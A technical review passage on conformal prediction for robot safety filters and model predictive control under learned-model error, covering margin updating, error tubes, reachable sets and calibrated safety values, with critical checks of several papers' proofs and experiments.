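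The guarantee for a single update holds with confidence 1 − δ and does not require κ < 1/3. However, the failure probabilities can add up over repeated updates. With δ = 0.05, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure in 20 updates is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it does not guarantee any chance that all 20 succeed.

### Simulation results

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare four rules: no margin, a single calibration, naive updating, which sets the new margin to q, and their explicit rule. Score coverage is the fraction of test runs whose largest error stays within the margin, and its target was 0.9 in both problems below.

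| Problem | Rule | Final margin | Score coverage | Stable or safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Pendulum | Calibrate once | 0.5271 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Naive updating | 0.5272 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Explicit rule | 0.5282 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | 0 | 0.262 |
| Maze | Calibrate once | 2.246 | 0.668 | 1.00 |
| Maze | Naive updating | 2.336 | 0.872 | 1.00 |
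| Maze | Explicit rule | 2.380 | 0.998 | 1.00 |

The problem barely appears in the pendulum study, where the calibrated bound was almost the same at the starting margin of 2 as at 0.53. This is probably because every run starts at the same value of the Lyapunov function and then moves towards the target, so the largest error may occur early whatever the margin. The explicit rule's final margin is slightly larger because its updates have not fully closed the gap between the starting margin and q. With κ = 0.8, each update removes about 56% of the remaining gap, leaving about 0.001 after nine updates.

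In the maze of 17 round obstacles, the learned model assumes that the robot's velocity equals the command. Near an obstacle, the true dynamics rotate the commanded velocity by 10° to 32°, depending on the obstacle, and there is also a slight drift. Each of the 20 episodes used 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs of 12 seconds. The first margin was 2.75, and runs under it gave q = 2.246. Using that value as the margin changed the controller enough for a third of the test runs to exceed it. With the explicit rule and κ = 0.3, the margin settled near 2.38 within about two episodes.

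The lower coverage of naive updating is harder to interpret. When a margin stops changing, the budget M is zero, so the naive and explicit rules have the same fixed points. After 20 episodes they should agree, as they nearly do for the pendulum. If naive updating had settled on the 198th of 200 scores as its margin, its coverage would average about 98.5%. The reported coverage is 87.2%, so naive updating probably either had not settled or used the ordinary 90% quantile, in which case 87.2% is within sampling error of the target.

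The third study simulates a quadrotor that has to fly between columns of 2 m radius, using a learned model that omits damping and motor noise. At the initial margin of 2, the quadrotor tries to go around the whole course. A single calibration lowers the margin to 0.671, but the quadrotor still gets stuck because the filter forbids the gaps it would have to enter. A large margin also makes it stop and start abruptly, which increases the model error and so seems to justify a large margin. The explicit rule breaks this cycle, and its final margin lets the quadrotor pass safely between the columns. Here the shift after calibration reduces the errors, and the benefit of updating is better performance.

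*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, shows a more severe loss of coverage. It applies the same rule to a car whose motion is known exactly and a pedestrian who moves away from the car. The predictor ignores this reaction, so the prediction error depends on where the car drives. With a single calibration, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the calibrated distance of the predicted path throughout a run. Naive updating also had coverage near zero in the early episodes, but coverage recovered once the margin settled. The robust rules kept coverage at the 90% target while reducing the margin to about 0.78.

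### Exceeding the bound without a collision

Under the single calibration, about 166 of the 500 maze runs had an error above the margin, yet none entered an obstacle's safety zone, which extends 25% beyond the obstacle's radius. With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The margin was therefore far more conservative than the 90% target required, even though its score coverage was too low.

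One reason is that the norm score is pessimistic. Rotating a velocity by 32° changes it by a vector 0.55 times as long as the velocity. If the robot is heading straight for an obstacle, the rotation slows its approach by 15%, but the full length of the change is still counted as a danger. If the robot is passing alongside, almost the whole change can push it towards the obstacle. The errors also exceeded the margin only slightly. The three positive margins in the table differ by only 6%, and a small excess matters only if it occurs close to an obstacle and points towards it.

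The maze therefore shows that the explicit rule keeps the error bound valid, but not that this prevents accidents. The study tested no margin between zero and 2.246, where failures must begin. The counterexample has no such slack, because the only directions are towards the line and away from it, and under the filter the error always points towards it. In both cases the formal guarantee depends on the error bound, so a designer who lets score coverage fall to 0.668 can no longer derive a 90% safety guarantee from that bound, even if the runs go well.

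### What the Lipschitz constants assume

Computing the constant β_T requires knowledge that conformal prediction was meant to make unnecessary, since L_x and L_u describe the unknown true dynamics. An engineer who knew how fast the error can vary could bound it at any state and command by the error at the nearest data point plus a multiple of the distance to that point. With dense enough data, this would bound the error everywhere with certainty. Collecting that much data is rarely practical, because a grid with ten values for each of a quadrotor's twelve state variables has a trillion points. Conformal prediction still avoids the need for such dense data, but after an update its guarantee depends on assumptions about the dynamics.

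Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose estimating β_T from data instead and subtracting the estimate's failure probability from the overall confidence. But the steepest change in a finite sample can never exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so an upper estimate needs a further assumption about what happens between the samples. Collisions violate the Lipschitz assumption. When the quadrotor flew without a margin, crashes raised the calibrated bound to about 250.

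The values of κ in the experiments (0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the quadrotor) appear in the paper's parameter lists without a derivation. For the maze, the formula for β_T gives a κ of at least several hundred, even if it includes only the controller's tracking gain of 0.6 and leaves out how sharply the filter reacts near obstacles. The observed sensitivity was much lower. When the margin fell by 0.37, from 2.75 to 2.38, the calibrated bound rose by about 0.13. That ratio of 0.36 is slightly above the assumed 0.3, though sampling error could explain the difference. The proven constant is too large to be useful, and the constant used in the experiments is an estimate. With κ = 700, each update would move the margin only 1/701 of the way to q, and halving the distance would take nearly 500 episodes of 200 runs each.

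A simpler procedure does not require a Lipschitz constant. The engineer fixes a margin r, runs the filter with that margin, and computes q from those runs at the stricter level. If q ≤ r, the margin is valid for this controller with confidence 1 − δ, because calibration and deployment use the same controller. The initial margins in all three studies pass this test, although they are larger than necessary. The counterexample fails it immediately. If the engineer tries several margins, δ must be divided among them. The test runs themselves have no guarantee, which may be acceptable in a simulator or with a person ready to intervene. The budget M is useful when each new controller must be safe from its first run.

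### Ambiguity sets

Another approach makes the bound hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, usually all distributions within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. This distance can be total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a coverage bound that falls by at most the total-variation distance between calibration and test data. If this distance is at most 0.05, a designer who wants 90% coverage can calibrate at 95%.

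An ambiguity set based on total-variation distance works badly when a new controller shifts every score slightly. If all calibration scores lie between 1.00 and 1.01 and all new ones between 1.02 and 1.03, the total-variation distance reaches its maximum of 1, and no finite bound covers the whole ambiguity set. Wasserstein distances handle this case better because they measure how far probability has to move, and a budget of M = 0.03 is enough to cover the shift.

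The designer still has to know how large the ambiguity set must be. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that existing control methods of this kind require knowing the set exactly, whereas their own method calculates the shift from the change of controller. But that calculation uses Lipschitz constants, which raise much the same difficulty. Other methods reweight the calibration data by likelihood ratios or adapt the threshold during operation. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) reviews reweighting for repeated policy updates. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the guarantees of one adaptive method cover only the long-run average of misses, and instead extends the sensitivity budget to teams of robots.

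## Predictive controllers with calibrated error tubes

A barrier filter tightens a condition on the current command, whereas a model predictive controller plans N commands ahead. At every time step, the controller searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective while keeping all N predicted states within the constraints. It then applies the first command, measures the new state and plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter works this way, minimizing the difference between the plan's first command and the proposed one.

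The predictions come from the learned model, so the robot drifts from the plan as model errors accumulate. A tube is a sequence of sets, one around each predicted state, that contain the true states as long as an error bound holds. The controller requires the whole tube to satisfy the constraints.

### Propagating a one-step bound

Let e_k be the distance between the true and the planned state after k steps. Suppose that the one-step model error is at most r and that the learned model stretches an existing deviation by a factor of at most L per step. Then e_{k+1} ≤ L e_k + r. The plan starts at the measured state, so e_0 = 0 and

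e_N ≤ r(1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1)).

For r = 0.05 m and L = 1.1, the radius is 0.80 m after ten steps and 2.86 m after twenty. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) warns that this growth can leave the controller with no feasible plan.

Feedback limits the growth of the error tube. Suppose the corridor robot plans in steps of half a second and the floor's slope adds a drift of up to 0.1 m/s, so that each prediction is wrong by up to 0.05 m. Without feedback, each deviation persists unchanged, so the errors can add up to a tube radius of 0.5 m after ten steps. If the robot corrects its speed by 0.4 m/s for every metre of deviation, each deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. The radius is then about 0.22 m after ten steps and never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 m. The plan must leave about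 0.09 m/s of the robot's speed range free for these corrections.

The bound r has to hold at all ten steps. If r is calibrated on errors at single instants with α = 0.05, adding up the ten failure probabilities guarantees only a 50% chance that it holds for the whole plan. Scoring each calibration run by its largest one-step error avoids this loss.

### Calibrating the error of the whole plan

Propagation assumes that every error pushes in the worst direction. If the corridor robot's errors were independent and uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 m, the deviation after ten steps would stay within about 0.18 m in 95% of runs, even without feedback. An engineer can get this smaller bound by comparing ten-step predictions with the actual outcomes and calibrating those errors directly. If the drift is constant, direct calibration gives 0.5 m, as propagation does.

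A bound that holds for all steps at once requires a single score per run. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) divides the error at each step by the largest error at that step in the training data, then takes the maximum over the run. Multiplying the conformal bound on this score by each step's divisor gives the radius at that step. Without the division, the large errors late in the plan would dominate the score. Stamouli and colleagues predict the motion of other agents, such as pedestrians, but the same score works for a robot's own deviation.

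*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) also calibrates complete error trajectories. The alternative is to bound each step separately and divide α among the steps. For ten steps and a total α of 0.05, each step gets 0.005, which requires at least 199 calibration runs, compared with 19 for complete trajectories.

A directly calibrated tube depends on the plans and feedback that produced its data. Calafiore avoids most of this dependence by considering linear systems with fixed feedback and disturbances that do not depend on the plan. The deviation then evolves independently of the planned states, and the engineer can generate calibration runs by replaying recorded disturbances. However, a learned model's error usually depends on the state and command, and Calafiore leaves a full theory for nonlinear systems open. With propagated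 tubes, the margin and the controller also depend on each other, but a one-step bound works for plans of any length if it holds at the states the robot visits.

### Weighted conformal prediction

When conditions change, an engineer may want some calibration examples to count more than others. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each example a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and gives the next example a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 1 + Σw_j, gives the normalised weights w̃_i. The bound q is the smallest score for which the examples with scores up to q have a combined normalised weight of at least 1 − α. If every weight is 1, q is the ordinary conformal bound.

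For any joint distribution of the data, the next score is at most q with probability at least

1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i.

Here d_i is the total-variation distance between the distribution of the whole data set and its distribution after example i and the next example swap places. For exchangeable data every d_i is zero, so weighting does not reduce coverage. For independent examples, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two examples.

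Suppose the corridor robot has 150 scores from dry floors and 50 from wet floors, and it is now on a wet floor. The total-variation distance between the dry and wet score distributions is 0.1, so d_i is at most 0.2 for a dry example. With α = 0.05 and equal weights, the guarantee falls to about 80%, because dry examples have three quarters of the weight. If dry examples get a weight of 0.1 and wet examples a weight of 1, the guarantee is about 90%. If the engineer misjudges the floor and swaps these weights, the guarantee is about 76%.

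Giving the dry examples zero weight would restore 95% coverage but leave only the 50 wet scores. The bound is finite only if the weights add up to at least 1/α − 1, so low weights have the same effect as a small calibration set. The distances d_i are usually unknown, so the engineer cannot calculate the actual loss of coverage. Another version of the method weights each example by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that practitioners have to estimate these ratios, which can also reduce coverage.

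### Margins from recent errors

*Uncertainty Quantification and Robustification of Model-based Controllers using Conformal Prediction* (Chee, Silva and colleagues, 2024) applies the weighted method while the robot runs. The score is the absolute one-step prediction error in each component of the state, and the calibration set is the last 150 time steps. The method does not assume exchangeability, but the guaranteed coverage is lower by the unknown sum of distances. At the paper's α = 0.01, the bound is finite only if the weights add up to at least 99, an average of 0.66 per score.

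Their algorithm leaves the existing controller unchanged and gives it a safer path to follow. A separate planner computes this path with the learned model. Each constraint aᵀx ≤ b becomes

aᵀx ≤ b − aᵀe,

where e contains the current conformal bounds for the state's components. This formula is correct only for non-negative coefficients. The constraint x ≥ 0.5, written as −x ≤ −0.5, would become x ≥ 0.5 − e, which is looser. Replacing aᵀe with the sum of |a_j|e_j corrects this.

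The planner uses the same e at every step of the plan, which Chee and colleagues say helps it find a solution. They claim that all N predicted states stay within e of the true ones, but their proof applies the one-step bound to predictions that each start from the true previous state, and an actual plan starts from the true state only at its first step. For the corridor robot with a constant drift, e would be 0.05 m, while the deviation without feedback reaches 0.5 m after ten steps. The safety claim therefore does not follow for plans of more than one step, and the method relies on frequent replanning and good tracking. Even if the proof held, adding up the failure probabilities would give a guarantee of at most 75% for their cart-and-pole problem, with N = 25 and α = 0.01, and no guarantee for their quadrotor, with N = 50 and α = 0.02.

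Chee and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a cart with a true mass of 1.5 kg, against 1 kg in the physical part of the model. A neural network learned the remaining error, and they doubled the margin as a precaution. The pole stayed within its limits in 30 runs with different noise, whereas the original controller, which had no constraints, sometimes violated them. Adding the tightened constraints directly to that controller left it without a solution at some point in 28 of the 30 runs, compared with five runs for untightened constraints. The separate planner always found a solution, probably because it looked 100 steps ahead instead of 25. In the quadrotor problem, the vehicle passed a cylinder of 1 m radius with more clearance than under the same tightening without the planner.

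### Tubes outside the training data

A robot may have to cross a region where it has no data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) lets the error bound vary with the planned state and command. A second neural network predicts a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the model error ε is likely to be in each direction. The score is the length of the error after scaling by this matrix, √(εᵀΣ⁻¹ε), so the bound on the next state is an ellipsoid. Each calibration example gets the weight ρ^d, where d is its distance from the planned state and command and ρ is a constant of at most 1.

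The paper bounds the shift by assuming that the total-variation distance between the score distributions at two points is at most a constant times the distance between the points. Since the paper's dynamics are deterministic, a trained model has exactly one score at each point. If two nearby points have slightly different scores, their score distributions are therefore at the maximum total-variation distance of 1. The assumption needs additional randomness, such as sensor noise, to make neighbouring distributions overlap. Even then, the designer has to know the constant to calculate the guarantee.

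The controller propagates the ellipsoids by system level synthesis, a method that optimises the plan and the feedback together. Its variables include matrices Φ_{k,j}, which describe how an error at step j affects the state and command at step k. A constraint g ≤ 0 becomes

g(z_k, v_k) + Σ_j ‖∇g(z_k, v_k)Φ_{k,j}‖ + (linearisation error) ≤ 0,

where z_k and v_k are the planned state and command. For the corridor robot with feedback, the sum is 0.05(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), as before. If the error bound rises to 0.10 m for the last five of the ten steps, the radius grows from 0.22 to 0.39 m. The optimiser can therefore narrow the tube by steering through regions where the model is accurate. In their experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues leave out the linearisation term because they find it small.

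The planner looks 15 steps ahead with α = 0.1/15 at each step, which gives 90% coverage for the whole plan before subtracting the loss from distribution shift. With this α, the bound is finite only if the weights add up to at least 149. For 2,250 calibration points, the average weight must therefore be at least 0.066, so the bound becomes infinite when the robot is too far from its calibration data. The theorem also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the robot visits, although the planner uses those data to choose its path.

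Srinivasan and colleagues compared this controller with one that has no margin and another that replaces the ellipsoid with a ball of fixed shape. In the second problem in the table, the training data had no samples from a strip around the obstacle, where the true dynamics turned the car towards it. The quadcopter had to fly around a sphere surrounded by a shell of unfamiliar dynamics. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the average smallest distance to the obstacle.

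| Problem | No margin | Ball | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, inside the training data | 10; 1.152 m | 10; 1.202 m | 10; 1.207 m |
| Car, crossing a gap in the data | 8; 1.315 m | 9; 1.376 m | 10; 1.464 m |
| Quadcopter | 4; 0.804 m | No result | 8; 0.809 m |

One of the quadcopter's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. The results favour the ellipsoid, but ten runs are too few to establish the difference. If two controllers had the same success rate, a gap at least as large as 8 successes against 4 would occur about 17% of the time. The distances appear to be measured from the obstacle's centre. If so, the quadcopter cleared the sphere, which has a radius of 0.8 m, by an average of 9 mm. Planning took 222 ms per step on a laptop, compared with 63 ms without a margin.

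A further experiment placed the car's whole course outside the training data. At first the errors fell outside the ellipsoid, so the stated coverage did not hold. The errors returned inside only as the controller added new observations to the calibration set. This happened faster with 2,250 initial points than with 4,250, probably because each new observation had more influence in the smaller set.

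### Switching to a worst-case prediction

A controller can stop relying on the learned prediction instead of widening the tube. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian, assuming that the car's own dynamics are known. Ten neural networks predict the pedestrian's next position. The score, which measures how strongly the networks disagree, is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of their predictions.

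While the score stays below a conformal threshold, the car keeps a fixed distance from the average predicted path, with no margin for prediction error. Above the threshold, it must avoid every position the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 m/s, which after one second is a disc of 4.5 m radius. Contreras and colleagues make no assumption about how the pedestrian's behaviour may shift, beyond the speed limit, but they rely on the networks disagreeing when behaviour shifts.

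The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 scores, so the probability of a false alarm is about 4% when the pedestrian behaves as in the calibration data. Conformal prediction does not bound the probability of missed changes or collisions. In simulations where the pedestrian suddenly ran at the car, the detector flagged 210 of 230 time steps after the change. The 20 misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs, so the car reacted roughly half a second late. The detector raised false alarms at 12 of 270 normal steps, or 4.4%.

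The car avoided collisions in these ten runs and in ten with normal pedestrians, and it got past the pedestrian in six of the latter. A controller that always used the worst-case region also avoided collisions but never reached its goal. A method with a fixed conformal margin around the predicted path also got past the normal pedestrian six times, but it collided when the pedestrian ran at the car. Contreras and colleagues also tested the detector on traffic recordings with Trajectron++, a larger prediction model. They flagged a whole trajectory if any step exceeded the threshold. This detected 91.7% of the altered trajectories but raised the false-alarm rate to 13.9%.

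### Recursive feasibility

The car's normal plan does not ensure that a worst-case plan will exist when the detector raises the alarm. A controller has recursive feasibility if a solution at one time step guarantees a solution at the next. The usual proof drops the first command of the old plan and appends a command that keeps the robot in a safe terminal region, such as a standstill far enough from the wall.

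With feedback, the corridor robot is at most 0.05 m from the old plan after one step, and this deviation shrinks to at most 0.05 × 0.8^k m after k more steps. The old propagated tube at step k + 1 is wider than the new one at step k by exactly this amount, so the shifted plan still satisfies the tightened constraints.

A directly calibrated tube can fail this test. Without feedback, the initial deviation persists, so the radius has to grow by its first-step value at every step, but the radius of 0.18 m for independent errors grows more slowly. Calafiore therefore accepts only tubes that pass explicit shift-compatibility tests. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) avoids the problem by starting each new plan at the next state of the old plan instead of the measured state. It calibrates one region for each time step of the whole task, so the shifted plan faces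 the same constraints as before.

These proofs assume that the tube stays the same from one plan to the next. If new data raise the one-step bound from 0.05 to 0.06 m, the radius after ten steps grows from 0.22 to 0.27 m, and a plan that barely satisfied the old constraint is now 4.5 cm too close. The controller may find another plan, but a robot already braking at its limit has none. With weighted scores, the bound can become infinite when the plan moves away from the data. Even a fixed bound fails with some probability, and the robot may then start its next plan outside the old tube. Srinivasan and colleagues recompute the bound at every step, and their guarantee for repeated planning assumes that each problem has a solution.

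Stamouli and colleagues solve a similar problem for predictions of other agents, where each new prediction brings a new region to avoid, which may block the old plan. Their controller keeps all earlier regions and requires each planned state to lie outside at least one region for that time, so the old plan always remains valid. This is safe because the regions are calibrated jointly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is inside every one of them, so a robot outside at least one cannot collide with it. The same method would be unsafe for a bound that grows in response to larger recent errors, because the earlier, smaller bound has then probably failed.

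Wabersich and Zeilinger allow the planning problem to become infeasible. When it does, their filter solves it again with a shorter horizon that ends when the last successful plan would have reached the terminal region. After that time, a terminal controller takes over. This works as long as the robot is still inside the tube of the last successful plan, so the robot's safety depends on the bound used for that plan.

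A bound on fixed unknown parameters makes recursive feasibility easier to prove. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) estimate the parameters of a linear system by least squares and derive a set that contains the true values with high probability. Assuming bounded disturbances, they prove that the controller remains feasible with high probability, but the proof does not extend to nonlinear learned models.

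## Reachable sets and learned safety values with calibrated error

A tube surrounds a single plan, while a reachable set covers every start in a given region and every command in a given range. An engineer can therefore check a reachable set before knowing which plan the robot will follow. Calibrated model error can widen a reachable set much as it widens a tube. A filter can instead use a learned safety value, which estimates the smallest clearance the robot will ever have starting from its current state. The engineer then calibrates the error of that value instead of the error of the predicted motion.

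### Inflating a reachable set

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, start from a linear model, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), and build the sets in five steps:

1. Estimate A and B by least squares from the training runs.
2. For each calibration run, start the model at the measured initial state and feed it the recorded commands without ever correcting it. The error at step k is the measured state minus the predicted one.
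3. Divide each component of the error by its standard deviation at that step in the training runs. The run's score is the largest absolute value over all components and steps.
4. Pass the whole start region and the whole command range through the model to get a predicted set for each step.
5. Add a box to each predicted set, with half-widths equal to q times the standard deviations.

The sets are zonotopes, each made up of all the points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed vectors, each scaled by its own number between −1 and 1. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix or adding two zonotopes gives another zonotope, so these operations are exact and fast.

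Suppose the model predicts that the corridor robot will be between 1.3 and 1.7 m from the wall after one second. If q times the standard deviation at that step is 0.08 m, the calibrated set runs from 1.22 to 1.78 m. A run whose score is at most q stays inside the calibrated sets at every step. Huang and colleagues use the stricter threshold with confidence 1 − δ. For 100 runs and α = δ = 0.05, that threshold is the second-largest score.

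This score is much less sensitive to a change of controller than the earlier scores. In a linear system, the prediction error is the sum of accumulated noise and the effect of errors in A and B. The noise has the same distribution under every controller, so policy-induced shift can enter only through the model error. If the learned model moves the corridor robot 0.49 m per step for each metre per second of command, and the true figure is 0.50 m, the error after five steps is 5 cm at 1 m/s and 7.5 cm at 1.5 m/s. If model error changes the score by at most ρ for all permitted starts and commands, the threshold q + 2ρ is valid for every controller. The factor of two is needed because model error may have lowered the calibration scores by ρ and may raise the new one by ρ. Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work, so their evidence on new controllers comes from simulation.

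They simulated a five-dimensional linear system for five steps of 0.05 s and compared their score with two that calibrate the set directly. One measures how far the true state lies outside the model's predicted set, and the other scales a box around the training states. The table gives the percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets at every step. The target was 95%.

| Test runs | Prediction error | Distance to predicted set | Box around states |
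|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at corners of the region | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start, constant extreme command | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The two direct methods produce sets with about a sixth of the volume, which makes them roughly 30% narrower in each of the five dimensions. The sets are narrower because calibration runs rarely reach the edge of what the start region and commands allow, and they fail when a new controller reaches that edge.

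Huang and colleagues also compared their conformal sets with those of an older method, which encloses every model consistent with the data and needs a known bound on the noise. Even with the true bound, the older method's sets had 2.6 times the volume of the conformal sets when the same disturbance acted on all five components, and 47 million times the volume when the disturbances were independent. These ratios correspond to sets about 1.2 and 34 times wider in each direction. But the older method's sets cover every noise sequence within the bound, while the conformal sets have to cover only 95% of runs.

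A filter that uses these sets cannot account for feedback narrowing them, because the predicted set allows any command in the range at every step. If the corridor robot may drive at anything from 0 to 1.5 m/s, the set is more than 3.75 m wide after five half-second steps. For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate local model at each time step. The guarantee still holds for runs like those in calibration, but the error no longer splits into noise and a small model term. Their nonlinear test system had no commands, so the test could not show whether coverage holds under a new controller.

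### One policy and many starting states

If the policy is fixed and the start is known, the predicted set shrinks to a single path. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, predict this path with a neural network and surround each predicted state with a ball of calibrated radius. They then sample N starting states and compute the fraction v for which every ball avoids the unsafe region. Their theorem states that the policy is safe with probability at least

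(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the finite sample of starts. The factor 1 − α is harder to justify. The theorem assumes a conformal guarantee "for every fixed initial state", but the calibration in the same paper provides coverage only on average over random starts. The assumption as printed is also stated for the wrong event. It requires the balls to avoid the unsafe region, but the proof needs the true path to stay inside the balls.

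Suppose that 60% of starts have balls clear of the unsafe region and that α = 0.1. Average coverage guarantees only that at least 50% of starts are both clear and correctly predicted, because all the prediction failures could fall among the clear starts. The engineer therefore has to subtract α from the clear fraction instead of multiplying it by 1 − α, which would give 54%. The difference is small when nearly all starts are clear, so the error in the theorem affects the overall figure less than its interpretation. A clear result for one particular start does not mean that the policy is safe from there with probability 0.9.

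Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 starts, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Their formula gives at most 0.83, even if all 2,000 starts are clear. Subtracting α gives 0.87 if the engineer also uses the stricter conformal threshold and reports the confidence levels separately instead of multiplying by 1 − δ.

They also train the policy to keep the balls away from the unsafe region, over a horizon that grows during training. On the cart and pole, this extended useful guarantees to at least 50 steps (2.5 s), while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone problems, some comparison policies matched the new method's guarantees, but only because they had learned to hover near the start.

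### Calibrating a learned safety value

In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the safety value of a state x is

V(x) = max over policies of [min over future times of h].

The worst moment is either now or later, so V satisfies V(x) = min{h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}, where f(x, u) is the next state. For the corridor robot with limited braking, V equals the earlier barrier function x − 0.5 − v²/2 while the robot drives towards the wall. Solving the equation on a grid becomes impractical in high dimensions, so engineers train one neural network to approximate V and another to act as the backup policy. Either network can be wrong.

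In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate how much the learned value overestimates safety. From each calibration state, they run the learned backup policy in simulation and record the value it achieves. The score is the learned value minus the achieved value, or zero if the difference is negative. They compare against the learned backup rather than the best possible policy because the filter can rely only on the learned backup.

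The filter predicts the next state under the main controller's command and accepts the command if that state's learned value exceeds q. Otherwise it hands control to the backup policy. If q is 0.2 m and the learned value is exact, the corridor robot driving at 2 m/s switches to the backup about 2.7 m from the wall instead of 2.5 m. The backup takes over in a state that passed the previous check, so it should succeed from there if the bound holds.

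Tabbara and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. They trained five pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states with α = 0.06. The value is based on ten times the distance to the nearest hazard, so the thresholds below correspond to distances of 0.09 to 0.24 units on a road two units wide.

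| Controller | q | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller alone | – | 46% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five, choosing again at each step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping one backup until the danger passes | – | 6% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so a single run changes the failure rate by two percentage points. Still, the five thresholds are in the same order as the failure rates, so an engineer could have picked the best network from the calibration data alone. The failure rate of 22% is consistent with α = 0.06 because α applies to one randomly chosen state, and a run contains up to 200 decisions.

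A large threshold can also cause failures because the filter switches to the backup policy early, in states that the policy rarely saw in training. Tabbara and colleagues found that a smaller α did not consistently reduce violations. They collected the calibration states with a filter that had no margin, so adding q changes which states the car visits.

The combined filter performed better than the worst of the five networks alone, but no better than the best. It accepts a command if any network rates it safe, so it tends to rely on the network that most overestimates safety. If each network's error bound fails with probability 0.06, the union bound guarantees only 70% coverage for the network the filter selects.

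A neural network can also represent a barrier function, as in Hsu and Tsukamoto's steering problem. Tabbara and colleagues describe a related method that uses conformal prediction to adjust such a network's safe set and then solves the usual quadratic program. Checking the barrier condition at random states can understate the risk along a path. Suppose the condition holds at 99% of states drawn at random from a five-metre corridor. The other 1% could be a strip 5 cm wide just before the line, which every robot approaching the line must cross. Running the backup policy to the end of the task avoids this problem because the conformal score then reflects the whole future path.

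### A threshold that adapts during operation

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents Adaptive Conformal Filtering, which updates the threshold while the robot runs. The filter works on a world model's internal state instead of a measured one. Before each step, a network predicts the safety value of the chosen command. After the step, the filter compares this prediction with a target computed from the current clearance and the learned value of the state the robot reached. The score is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the target, and q is an order statistic of all the scores so far.

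The level α that selects this order statistic falls after each error and rises after each correct step. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, one error lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.055, and nine correct steps return it to 0.1. If repeated errors push α too low for the number of stored scores, q becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

In the long run, the target falls below the predicted bound in at most a fraction α of steps, but the target comes from learned functions. If the networks give every state the same clearance and the same positive value, prediction and target always agree, so the filter records no errors even if the robot drives into a wall. Tabbara and colleagues' score would detect this error, but it requires running the backup policy from thousands of states.

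Huriot and colleagues conclude that at least a fraction 1 − α of the steps under the main controller satisfy the learned safety constraint. This does not follow from a limit on the error rate over all steps. If the main controller is active half the time and α = 0.1, all the errors may fall in that half, where they would make up 20% of the steps. In simulations with a car and with a robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard test environment, the adaptive filter still had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold.

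### Conformal prediction, scenario optimization and test runs

Because their margin changes the states the car visits, Tabbara and colleagues also test the finished filter directly on N new runs. They state that if k runs fail, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Their proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting the failures. Dietrich and colleagues call the same step a mistake in another paper, because conformal prediction requires α to be fixed before seeing the data. They correct it with a union bound over all possible values of k.

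The holdout method is a simpler remedy. It leaves the filter unchanged and computes the largest failure probability compatible with k failures in N runs. For the combined filter's two failures in 50 runs, it gives a safe-run probability of at least 88% with 95% confidence, while the repaired conformal argument gives only 79%. The holdout figure is also the 5% quantile of Tabbara and colleagues' Beta distribution, so that distribution still gives valid limits even though the proof is wrong.

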